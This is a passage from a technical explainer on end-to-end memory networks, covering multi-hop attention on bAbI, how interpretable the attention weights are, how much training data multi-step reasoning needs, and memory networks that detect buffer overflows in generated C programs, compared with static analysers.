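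Liu and Perez compared the gated network with their own reimplementation of MemN2N, training each many times and keeping the run that did best on held-out questions. Using a separate gate for each hop raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 87.3% with 1,000 training questions per task, and from 94.1% to 96.3% with 10,000. The gains varied by task. With the smaller training set, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 99.0% on questions about who gave what to whom, but only from 58.5% to 61.2% on three-fact questions. Positional reasoning rose from 48.1% to 58.3%, which is still poor for yes/no questions. Path finding barely changed with the smaller set (11.3% and 11.5%) but rose from 47.2% to 69.0% with the larger one.

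So controlling how each read enters the state does help, but mostly not on the questions that chain the most facts.

### Do attention weights show how the network reasons?

The milk trace looks like a person working out the answer, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues say their examples show that MemN2N learns to focus on the correct supporting sentences. In an appendix with more traces, they say it does so on most of the tasks, and they mark its mistakes in red. These are chosen examples, and they don't report how often the weights land on the marked supporting facts across the test questions.

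If a trace shows a weight of zero for a line on every hop, that line contributed nothing to the answer, because each MemN2N slot holds a single sentence. A heavily weighted line may still have contributed words that the answer matrix then discarded, and the weights do not show which word in the line mattered.

Other attention models are harder to interpret. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with other measures of how much each input matters, such as the slope of the output with respect to that input. In networks that first pass the text through a recurrent encoder, the two agreed only weakly. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks or searched for very different ones, and often found that the output hardly changed. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputes their conclusion and proposes further tests,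 including a simple diagnostic network for checking whether attention weights are valid. Also, if another set of weights gives the same answer, the original set wasn't the only one possible, but the network may still have relied on it.

It is unclear how far this carries over to MemN2N. A recurrent encoder mixes each word with the words before it, so a weight on one position is partly a weight on its neighbours. MemN2N avoids this by using separate slots. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) offers some evidence that the difference matters. For a plain LSTM with attention, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.56, 0.16 and 0.39 on bAbI's one-, two- and three-fact tasks. For a version designed to make the vectors it attends to less alike, it was 0.91, 0.70 and 0.67. I expect MemN2N to behave more like the second network, though these figures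 come from LSTMs.

The data raise a separate doubt, because a network might get the answer without following the question at all. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this with a key-value memory network, a close relative of MemN2N, set to three hops. They kept each story with its answer but gave it a randomly chosen question, and trained the network on the result. In a second version they kept the question and scrambled the story. These are some of the accuracies:

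| Task | Intact data | Story only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100% | 53% | 18% |
| Two supporting facts | 100% | 86% | 17% |
| Three supporting facts | 39% | 60% | 22% |
| Two-argument relations | 100% | 59% | 22% |
| Counting | 94% | 85% | 48% |

On 14 of the 20 tasks, the network answered more than half the questions correctly from the story alone. On size reasoning, it scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with both the story and the question. On three-fact questions, it did better without the real question than with it, so its 39% score there is probably due as much to a bad training run as to the difficulty of the task.

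The 86% on two-fact questions matters most for the milk trace. If only one object in a story has been handled recently, a network could guess what the question will be without reading it. It would still have to find the line about the object and then the line about its carrier, so its attention weights could look just like those in the trace. The gain from a second hop doesn't show that the network is following the question either, since the shortcut may also take more than one read. A better test would be to ask different questions about the same story and check that the weights and the answer change together.

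In the lecture slides *Memory Networks for Language Understanding*, Weston also noted that the sophisticated reasoning seen on bAbI doesn't always show up as clearly on real data.

### From hops to transformers

A transformer layer contains an operation much like a hop. The transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) adds the output of each attention step to its input, as MemN2N adds o to u, and then rescales the sum. The attention step is the same weighted read, except that it divides the scores by the square root of the key vectors' dimension to keep them from growing too large. Liu and Perez had already compared MemN2N's update to the shortcut connections of residual networks, which were developed for image recognition.

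The largest difference is that MemN2N updates only the state, whereas each layer of a transformer's encoder also updates every stored vector using all the others. The encoder therefore needs more computation. For 50 slots, MemN2N computes 50 scores per hop, while an encoder layer with 50 positions computes 2,500 for each set of weights.

Each transformer layer also reads several times in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight attention heads, each with its own weights, because a single head averages together information that the network may need to keep apart. *Universal Transformers* (2018) describes a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, much like layer-wise sharing, and includes attention traces on bAbI stories with four heads at every step. Each step in those traces therefore has four sets of weights to interpret, compared with one in MemN2N.

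A transformer layer also passes each position through a small feed-forward network after the read. MemN2N's standard update has no such network, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested a version that added a nonlinearity, setting the negative entries of the state to zero after each hop. With 10,000 training questions per task, this version's error was 2.3% on path finding, against 66.5% for the standard network, and 18.6% on positional reasoning, against 40.7%. They called the nonlinearity crucial for these two tasks, which extra hops had not helped. But this version also had 100 dimensions instead of 20 and a different weight-sharing scheme, so the nonlinearity may not account for all of the improvement.

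A transformer's feed-forward layers can be seen as reads from a memory. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) replaced the layer's nonlinear function with softmax, which turned the layer into attention over a fixed set of learned slots that don't depend on the text. They then merged those slots with the slots that come from the text and dropped the feed-forward layer, without making the transformer worse at predicting text.

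The same paper describes the 2015 network as a model that predicts one word after another using self-attention, meaning attention by a sequence over itself. That description fits the word-prediction version only loosely, because its state starts as a constant vector and the stored words never update. Vaswani and colleagues mention end-to-end memory networks in one sentence, describing them as having a recurrent attention mechanism and performing well on simple questions and language modelling. They present the transformer as the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention.

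Weston's slides also treat the attention used in machine translation as a memory network that makes only one hop. The first workshop on reasoning, attention and memory was held in 2015. The organisers of its 2025 successor at COLM, a language modelling conference, placed that first meeting just before the invention of transformers, when many of the components had only recently appeared. Weston was scheduled to open the 2025 workshop, and Sukhbaatar to speak on lessons from memory architectures.

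## Why multi-step questions need many training examples

MemN2N can use extra hops to chain facts together, but it needs far more examples to learn a chain than a single lookup. After 1,000 training questions, the three-hop network answers every one-fact question correctly but gets 40.3% of three-fact questions wrong. Chains take more examples to learn because the training data doesn't mark which lines matter, gradient descent often settles on a poor solution, and the number of possible chains multiplies with every step.

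### Learning without marked facts

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared MemN2N with the bAbI team's extended memory network, which learns from marked supporting facts. These are the percentages of wrong answers with 1,000 and 10,000 training questions per task, with a separate network for each task:

| Task | Marked facts, 1,000 | MemN2N, 1,000 | Marked facts, 10,000 | MemN2N, 10,000 | Larger MemN2N, 10,000 |
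|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two supporting facts | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three supporting facts | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Counting | 15.0 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Basic induction | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 51.8 |
| Positional reasoning | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 18.6 |
| Path finding | 64.0 | 82.8 | 31.9 | 66.5 | 2.3 |
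| Average of all 20 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The larger MemN2N has 100 dimensions and a nonlinearity after each hop. The ordinary MemN2N makes about twice as many errors as the network with marked facts at both training set sizes. Training a single MemN2N on all 20 tasks together lowers its average error to 12.4% with 1,000 questions per task.

The need for more training examples is clearest on three-fact questions. Ten times the data cuts MemN2N's error from 40.3% to 9.3%, which still falls short of the 95% accuracy needed to pass. Weston and colleagues found that the network with marked facts needs 250 questions to reach that accuracy for one fact, 500 for two and 500 for three, so they detected no increase from the second fact to the third. MemN2N, which trains without marked facts, missed 95% on three-fact questions even with 20 times as many questions.

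A training example that marks the supporting lines carries much more information than one that gives only the answer. Marking three lines in order in a 50-line story picks out one of 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 possibilities, which is about 17 bits. An answer that names one of six rooms carries less than 3 bits. A network that attends to the wrong lines will also name the right room by luck about one time in six, and gradient descent then strengthens its attention to those lines.

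After a wrong answer, a correction passes through the softmax to the attention weights, but it is spread over up to 50 weights in each of three hops, with no indication of which hop went wrong. Later hops also depend on earlier ones. Until the first hop finds the line about the milk, the state doesn't contain the name of the person carrying it, so the second hop cannot learn to look for that person.

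More training examples do not help every network. On three-fact questions, the hard-choice network that guesses its supporting facts from shared words got 76.4% wrong with 1,000 examples and 79.5% wrong with 10,000, presumably because its rule picks wrong lines however many examples there are. An LSTM did not improve either, getting 80.0% wrong with 1,000 examples and 83.1% wrong with 10,000.

The comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of marking the facts, since the two networks also differ in design. Even without marks, the larger MemN2N beats the bAbI team's network on positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000 questions. Basic induction accounts for more than half of the larger MemN2N's average error. Over the other 19 tasks, its error averages 1.7%, compared with 3.3% for the network with marked facts. With enough data and a better update, a memory network can therefore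 largely do without marks, though its failure on induction has a different cause.

### Training runs that get stuck

Training results depend on the network's random starting values, so keeping the best of ten runs, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues did, can produce a working network even when most runs fail. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten runs require ten times the computation but no extra examples, so part of the difficulty of multi-step questions is finding a solution during training rather than a shortage of data.

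On basic induction questions ("What color is Greg?"), MemN2N with position encoding had an error rate of 52.1% with 1,000 training examples and 48.6% with 10,000, so ten times the data barely helped. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then tried a "linear start". They removed the softmax from every hop, trained the network until its error on held-out questions stopped falling, then put the softmax back and continued training. The error rate fell to 1.6% with 1,000 examples and 0.1% with 10,000.

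"End-To-End Memory Networks" reports that a linear start, in which training begins without the softmax in the memory layers, seems to help the network avoid local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves. One possible reason is the slope of the softmax, the rate at which a slot's weight p changes with its own score, which is p(1 − p). At the start of training the embeddings are small random numbers, so 50 slots get weights of about 0.02 each, and the slope is also about 0.02. Without the softmax, each slot's weight is simply its score, and the slope is 1. A correction that has to pass through the softmax weights of two hops shrinks to about 0.0004 of its size, before the embeddings scale it further. The slope is also only about 0.01 for a slot with a weight of 0.99, so a hop that has settled on the wrong line gets little correction.

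The linear start does not always help. With 1,000 examples, it lowered the average error from 20.3% to 16.3% but raised the error on questions such as "What is north of the bedroom?" from 3.8% to 11.6%. With 10,000 examples, the average fell from 9.4% to 7.2%, and all of that improvement came from induction. It also does not help networks with layer-wise sharing, such as the larger MemN2N, learn induction. It isn't clear whether these networks cannot represent the solution or training fails to find it.

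### Chains that multiply

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of training data needed grows with the length of the reasoning chain. They trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. The facts describe 500 invented people in five layers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as instructor, teacher and advisor, and each relation points to a random person in the next layer.

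The training text contains a profile of each person that lists all 20 facts about them, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model must answer with a name without writing anything first. Yao and colleagues tested the model on 3,000 questions that were not in the training text. A model that does well on these questions has learned to combine facts, because it has seen every fact but not these combinations.

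A question with k steps names a sequence of k relations, and there are 20 choices for each. That gives 20^k sequences for each starting person, and all questions start from the 100 people in the bottom layer:

| | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation sequences per person (20^k) | 400 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
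| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Test accuracy | 99.9% | 94.6% | 100% |

Three-step questions needed 10 times as much training data as two-step questions, and four-step questions needed 100 times as much. Accuracy on three-step questions rose abruptly, from 4.9% with five times the two-step data to 94.6% with 10 times. Four-step accuracy rose just as abruptly, from 6.3% with 50 times the data to 100% with 100 times. Yao and colleagues tested only seven amounts of data, so the true thresholds lie somewhere between the largest amount that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

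Each added step required ten times as much training data, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold, so the model was not memorising every chain. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, three-step questions required 5 times the two-step data and four-step questions required 20 times. Larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same multiples there. In the larger world, a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text also needed 10 times the two-step data for three steps and 100 times for four.

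A longer chain involves both more facts and more combinations of relations. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues kept four steps but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The model then learned four-step questions from as much data as two-step questions need, because both have the same number of possible relation sequences (1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 400). As they allowed more relations in those positions, the data requirement rose quickly. They conclude that it depends on the number of combinations rather than the number of facts in the chain. However, the experiment may not fully separate the two, because the model could learn the two fixed relations as a single lookup from the starting person to the person two steps on, which would also shorten the chain.

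Longer chains also need deeper models. Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers in the smaller world, and these are the test accuracies:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 steps | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 steps | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

One experiment on a 12-layer model replaced the internal vectors at one layer with those from a question whose chain passed through a different person at one step. Changing the person at the first step mattered most in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later steps mattered in later layers. The model looks up one person after another through successive layers, much as MemN2N does over its hops.

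They also proved that a transformer with L layers, H attention heads, d dimensions and p-bit numbers needs L ≥ k/(8pdH), assuming that the attention weights do not depend on the starting person. Depth must therefore eventually grow with k if everything else stays fixed, but the bound is far too weak to explain the table. With 32-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, it requires only about two millionths of a layer for four steps, so the evidence for small models comes from the measurements.

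### Facts in weights and facts in slots

Yao's transformers store facts in their weights. For example, Jennifer's instructor is Robert throughout training and testing, and the model has to store that fact before it can use it. A memory network gets its facts from the story, and these change from one story to the next, so it has to learn how to search the story rather than memorize where John is. The factors of 10 and 100 therefore do not carry over to MemN2N.

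The count of 20^k doesn't apply to bAbI either, because its two-fact questions always go from an object to its carrier and then to a place. That leaves roughly one sequence of relations, as in the experiment that fixed the first two. In a memory network, the number of ways to pick lines from the story multiplies instead, and marking the right lines removes that problem. This fits the bAbI team's results, where the network needed 500 questions for two facts and 500 for three. In a task with many relations, such as questions about a family tree, the number of possible sequences would multiply again to some extent.

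A model that stores facts in its weights can also learn a fact without being able to use it in a multi-step question. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on facts about 200 entities and on two-step questions that used only 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts, and accuracy on two-step questions built from them stayed near zero. Accuracy reached 100% when the training text also presented every fact with a placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position of a question's second step. This failed when only the 5% were presented this way or when the two-step questions were left out of training.

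Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trace the same failure to the entity that links the two facts. In "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and "Robert's teacher is William", Robert is first an output and then an input, and nothing in training forces the model to treat the two as the same. After they added examples that map each linking entity to itself, models could answer two-step questions without having trained on any. Accuracy was almost perfect with one relation for the first step, but it kept falling as the number of relations rose to nine. The paper attributes the success to a direct association between the first entity and the answer rather than two lookups. Venuto and Venuto found that the method failed in their own setting, which has 20 relations.

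MemN2N could have a milder form of this problem. With adjacent sharing, what the network learns about a name in one hop does not automatically apply in the next, as it does with layer-wise sharing. Similarly, Venuto and Venuto mention evidence that transformers that reuse their layers can apply what they have learned to new combinations and longer chains.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a case in between, where half the links are in the prompt and half are in the model's weights. In their example, the prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question is which day John plays. The model must already know that a quarterback plays football. The mathematical version has N items and k steps. Each step follows one hidden link, which the model must learn, and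 one link from the prompt.

The hidden links form k arrangements of N items, so there are (N!)^k possibilities. Counting the information in each answer suggests that about N × k examples could identify the right one. But Wang and colleagues proved that if every training example has the full k steps, a broad class of learners used to model gradient descent needs a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. So most of the difficulty comes from how these learners search for the rule, rather than from too little information in the examples.

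A transformer can solve a k-step task with log₂k + 1 layers, so four steps take three layers. Each stored vector starts with one link, and every layer joins neighbouring stretches of the chain, so the vectors cover two steps, then four, then eight. MemN2N cannot do this because its memory slots never change, so it has to follow the chain from the question onwards.

### Easier questions first

Yao and colleagues also tried a curriculum, which adds harder examples in stages. Training began with two-step questions, then added three-step and finally four-step questions. With this order, the model needed only 2 times as many examples to learn three-step questions as it did for two-step questions, and 5 times as many for four-step questions, not counting the easier questions. The need for data still grew with each step, but even with the easier questions included, the total was far smaller than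 without the curriculum. For four steps, the model saw 100,000 four-step questions and 132,000 easier ones, compared with 2,000,000 without the curriculum.

It mattered that the easier questions came first. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same questions in from the beginning, four-step questions still needed 100 times as many training examples as two-step questions. They found that under the curriculum the model develops the lookup for the first step in its lower layers, then builds the later steps on top. A model that sees mostly questions with many steps has to develop all the lookups at once.

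Easier examples also help in theory. Wang and colleagues proved that if the training data include chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the number of examples and the computation needed grow only polynomially with N and k. This holds whether the lengths are presented in order or all at once.

The bAbI results may show the same effect. With 1,000 training questions per task, the MemN2N trained on all 20 tasks together got 21.9% of three-fact questions wrong, compared with 40.3% for the network trained only on three-fact questions. The one- and two-fact questions may have taught the joint network the shorter lookups. But it also had 50 dimensions instead of 20, and 20 times as many training questions in total, so the comparison is only suggestive.

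### Writing out the steps

A language model can also write down its intermediate results before it answers, called a chain of thought. For the question about Jennifer, it would write "Robert" and then "William", and training can check each name separately. MemN2N's intermediate results are states that the training examples don't label. Marked supporting facts allow a similar check for a memory network because they give the right answer for each search.

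Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, worked out how much showing the intermediate steps can reduce the number of training examples needed. They consider an unknown rule that is applied T times, each time reading a string of symbols and adding one symbol to the end. The last symbol is the answer. If the training examples show all T added symbols, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If they show only the last symbol, the number can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the kind of rule. Both results assume that the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, which limits how varied the rules can be.

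Linear growth is much milder than the hundredfold increase that Yao and colleagues measured, because Hanneke and colleagues count examples and put no limit on computation. For example, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that learning from answers alone takes at most about M/ε times as many examples as learning from written steps, where M is the length of the chain and ε the error rate allowed, apart from constant factors. But the learner in the proof tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps, and 100 questions with four yes/no steps each can be filled in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. Gradient descent cannot search like that, but extra examples can make its search easier.

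Some written steps are more useful than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of the steps by how quickly they rule out a wrong rule. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right answer to 99% of questions but the right steps and answer to only 50%. The chance that a question fails to rule it out is 0.99 if training checks only answers and 0.5 if it checks the steps too. The measure is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, which is 0.01 for answers alone and 0.69 with steps, so checking the steps rules out the wrong rule with about 1/69 as many examples. If the wrong rule gets the steps right whenever it gets the answer right, checking the steps adds nothing. The benefit should be greatest where a network can often get the right answer in the wrong way, as Kaushik and Lipton found on bAbI.

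Written steps also let a model learn links instead of whole chains. In Yao's larger world, 8,000 links lead to 16,000,000 four-step questions. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that the number of examples transformers needed was proportional to the number of links, not the much larger number of paths. This result was for de Bruijn graphs, in which neighbouring points stand for overlapping strings, and it held only when the written steps made the overlap explicit.

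Multi-step questions can require a larger model as well as more data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers that store N entities with R relations each. Its constructions for answering k-step questions in a single pass use k layers. They also need either layers wide enough to each hold all N × R facts or embeddings with on the order of R^k dimensions, which for 20 relations and four steps is again 160,000. The paper proves a lower bound showing that a single pass cannot avoid a trade-off of this kind. If the model writes out the steps, one layer is enough, and the embeddings grow in proportion to R and only slightly with k, because each written name returns to the model as a new input that carries its own facts.

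Single-pass models can make up some of the difference with more layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that deeper transformers came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on logical deduction when trained on data with shortcuts removed.

The cases most like a memory network put the links in the prompt. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a one-layer transformer the edges of a tree in random order and asked for the path from a given point to the root. They proved that gradient descent, using training examples that show the steps, teaches the model to write the path one point at a time and to solve trees it has never seen. At each step, its attention picks out the edge that starts from the current point, which is a single MemN2N read,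 and the model writes the result. To give the path from the root to the point, the model needs a second attention head and first writes the path from the point to the root.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained a model without showing it the steps, checking only its final answer. Each prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, and the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for every chain length in a single pass. A one-layer model can solve it by writing out intermediate points. They proved that training on final answers alone teaches the model to follow the chain, provided that some questions start near the end of the chain. Without these easy questions, training barely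 changes the model for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of equations whose variables depend on one another. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at the hardest level after training only on that level, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of all levels. When the mixture stopped at two-thirds of the maximum difficulty, the model still solved 91.6% of the hardest problems.

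## Buffer overflows as question answering: the experiments on C code

Answering a bAbI question with three supporting facts takes a chain of lookups that usually ends in a word from the story. Checking a C program for a buffer overflow takes a similar chain, but it ends in a comparison of two numbers.

An array, or buffer, in C is a row of memory cells numbered from 0, so an array of length 24 has cells 0 to 23. C does not stop a program from writing past the end, for example to cell 30. Such a write, called a buffer overflow, overwrites whatever the program keeps next to the array, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

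Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Prediction of Buffer Overruns from Raw Source Code*, turned the search for these flaws into question answering. The lines of code are the story, the line that writes to the array is the question, and the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". A program in their style might contain these lines:

1. `int entity_4 = 30;`
2. `char entity_7[24];`
3. `int entity_1 = 12;`
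4. `entity_7[entity_4] = 'x';`

Line 4 is the question, and it includes an array and a variable but not the array's length or the variable's value. The length, 24, is in line 2, and the value, 30, is in line 1. Line 3 is irrelevant. The write is unsafe because 30 is not below 24.

The network is a slightly modified MemN2N with three hops, and it stores each line of code in one memory slot. Position encoding lets the network distinguish `strcpy(a, b)`, which copies b into a, from `strcpy(b, a)`. The last layer turns the state into one number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe).

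The network gives each number its own embedding, as it does each word, and has no built-in information that, for example, 30 lies between 29 and 31. Choi and his colleagues could have extracted the numbers with a parser, but they wanted a method without hand-written rules.

### Four levels of generated programs

Choi and colleagues decided against training on the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small flawed programs for testing code analysis tools, although it was the obvious choice. In the published version of the paper, they explain that its samples differ only in small details, so a network would learn those details and ignore the rest of the code, and that many samples depend on functions in other files.

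The experiments use C programs produced by a generator. Each program is a single function, 16 lines long on average, that declares some variables, gives them random sizes and values up to 100, and ends with one array access. The generator assigns names such as `entity_4` at random, so the network cannot associate a name with a role. It also includes as many as four dummy variables that are irrelevant to the question.

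The team trained on 10,000 programs and tested on 1,000 at each of four levels of difficulty. They compared the memory network with an LSTM and with a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring tokens. These are the accuracies:

| Level | What the programs contain | CNN | LSTM | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct writes to one cell | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
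| 2 | Copies from one array to another as well | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Array lengths taken from a variable | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 4 | All of these, and variables that change value | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The memory network barely declines from level 1 to level 4, while the LSTM loses 13 points. Choi and colleagues attribute the LSTM's good result at level 1 to the array's length always coming before the index, which lets it compare the two numbers without tracing any variable. This shortcut fails from level 3 on, where the LSTM has to work out which number a variable holds. The memory network also trained about eleven times as fast as the LSTM (0.63 seconds per pass through the data against 7.13), because it sums the word vectors in each line and then processes only whole lines.

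A printed attention trace shows a network following such a chain. The program copies six characters into an array whose length comes from a variable. The first hop put all its weight on the line that creates the array, the second on the declaration of the array being copied, and the third on `entity_1 = 48;`, which sets the length. An earlier line that set the same variable to 31 got almost no weight. The network answered "safe" with 99.99% confidence, which is correct because 48 exceeds 6. This is one chosen example, and the second hop was unnecessary because the question itself contains the number 6.

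After training, nearby numbers had similar embeddings and distant numbers did not, and one of the 32 dimensions rose fairly steadily as the numbers went from 1 to 100. Choi and colleagues conclude that the network learned the notion of numbers from the safe and unsafe labels alone. However, the ordering covers only the hundred or so tokens in the training programs.

### Valid programs with conditions and loops

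Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos (2018), in *Towards security defect prediction with AI*, reran the experiment at Carnegie Mellon University and built a harder one. They objected that Choi's programs are not valid C, so no compiler or code analysis tool can process them. The programs also have no conditions or loops.

Their rerun of level 4 gave lower scores than Choi's. They measured F1, which combines precision, the share of warnings that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe writes that the network finds:

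F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Over ten runs, F1 ranged from 59.6 to 77.9, with a median of 71.3. Choi and colleagues had reported 82, averaged over the ten runs with the lowest training error. They did not state how many runs they chose from, and Sestili and colleagues suspect it was many more than ten. Choosing from a large pool would inflate the average, but the two networks also differed. Sestili's version used a learning rate of 0.001 because Choi's rate of 0.01 gave no acceptable results. It also randomly dropped parts of the slot vectors during training and passed each read through a learned matrix and a rescaling step before adding it to the state.

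Another change added a line number to the start of each line, which serves the same purpose as MemN2N's time encoding. The order of the lines matters at level 4. Suppose a program sets a variable to 31, changes it to 48, creates an array of that length and copies 40 characters into it. The copy is safe. If the change to 48 comes after the array's creation, the array has only 31 cells and the copy overflows. Both programs contain the same lines, so a network without line numbers gives them the same answer and gets one of them wrong.

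The harder test is s-bAbI, a generator of small C programs that compile. Sestili, Snavely and colleagues published the code as *sa-bAbI*, so anyone can generate new programs, run three analysis tools on them and score the results. Each program is a single function with at least one condition, loop or call to `rand()`, which returns a random number that can't be predicted from the code. A program has up to ten variable names and at most three conditions or loops, and its numbers run from 0 to 99. Apart from the control flow, each line does one simple thing, such as declaring a variable, setting it to a number, adding 1 to it or writing a character to an array.

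The generator labels every array write as safe or unsafe, and also as conditional or tautological. A write is conditional if its safety depends on control flow. Suppose one branch of an `if` sets `entity_5` to 12, the other sets it to 80, and a later line writes to cell `entity_5` of a 50-cell array. If the condition depends on `rand()`, the program might take either branch, so the label is "unsafe". A write is tautological if the program sets its index exactly once, outside all conditions and loops, so a reader needs only the index and the array's length to tell whether the write is safe.

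The labels assume that the program continues after an unsafe write, although a real program might crash there. Sestili and colleagues wanted a tool that lists every flaw in a function at once, including flaws in lines that never run.

### How the score grows with training data

Sestili and colleagues trained ten memory networks at each of five training set sizes and tested them on 38,400 new programs containing 76,549 array writes.

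| Training programs | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| 9,600 | 84.8 |
| 19,200 | 88.5 |
| 38,400 | 90.1 |
| 76,800 | 91.3 |
| 153,600 | 91.7 |

The first doubling of the training set raises the score by 3.7 points and the last by 0.4, so more programs of the same kind would probably not bring the score much closer to 100. The spread between runs also shrinks, from 77.8–87.4 for the ten networks with the least data to 90.9–92.5 for the ten with the most. Even with 76,800 programs, however, one network reached only 79.6, while the others at that size scored between 90.6 and 91.9.

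About 59% of the writes in this test are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.587, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 74.0. The best-trained networks get about two thirds of the way from that baseline to 100.

### Comparison with static analysers

Static analysers examine a program without running it, using rules that experts wrote. A sound analyser never misses a flaw, and a complete one never raises a false alarm. No analyser can be both for every program, because no algorithm can decide for all programs whether an index stays within its array.

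Sestili and colleagues tested four static analysers. Frama-C is designed to be sound. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with a description that covers all of them, such as a range. After an `if` that sets an index to 12 or 80, such a tool can record that the index lies between 12 and 80 and warn about a write to a 50-cell array. This method occasionally raises a false alarm, for example when the program can never take the branch that sets the index to 80. The Clang static analyser follows possible paths through the code but, by default, cuts loops short to save time, so it can miss an index that leaves the array only after many iterations. The other two were Cppcheck, whose method has little published description, and a commercial tool that the paper does not name.

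Frama-C assumes that a program stops at its first overflow, so it gives no warning about later ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers made a "sound" subset of the test writes. In each program they kept the unsafe write with the lowest line number and the safe writes above it, which left 51,468 writes, or 67%. The table gives the results in percent, with medians of ten runs for the memory network:

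| | Precision, all writes | Recall, all writes | F1, all writes | F1, sound subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 95.4 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Clang | 99.9 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 84.9 |
| Commercial tool | 100 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| Cppcheck | 96.7 | 68.8 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| Frama-C | 100 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 98.6 |

The memory network finds more of the unsafe writes than any analyser on the full set, though its lead over the commercial tool is smaller than the spread between its runs. About one in 22 of its warnings is false, whereas Frama-C and the commercial tool raise no false alarms. Their perfect precision is weak evidence of how they would perform on real code, since s-bAbI contains no safe writes tricky enough to cause false alarms.

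On the subset that suits it, Frama-C scores 98.6, with a recall of 97.2%. Sestili and colleagues attribute the few cases it misses to flaws in the subset rather than in the tool. For example, the unsafe write with the lowest line number may be in a branch that the program never takes, and Frama-C correctly ignores it. Frama-C's general rules about how C programs behave therefore nearly solve s-bAbI without any training examples, while the memory network still makes mistakes after training on 153,600 programs.

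The Clang analyser's F1 of 72.9 is slightly worse than the 74.0 for answering "unsafe" every time. A programmer would still prefer Clang, because nearly all its warnings are right. F1 gives false alarms and missed flaws equal weight, but false alarms may matter more to a programmer who checks each warning by hand.

### Where the memory network goes wrong

During training the networks had to choose among four labels: conditional safe, conditional unsafe, tautological safe and tautological unsafe. These are the median counts for the ten networks with the most training data:

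| True label | Judged safe | Judged unsafe | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, safe | 11,378.5 | 1,324.5 | 89.6% |
| Conditional, unsafe | 4,230 | 21,465.5 | 83.5% |
| Tautological, safe | 18,226 | 672 | 96.4% |
| Tautological, unsafe | 947 | 18,303 | 95.1% |

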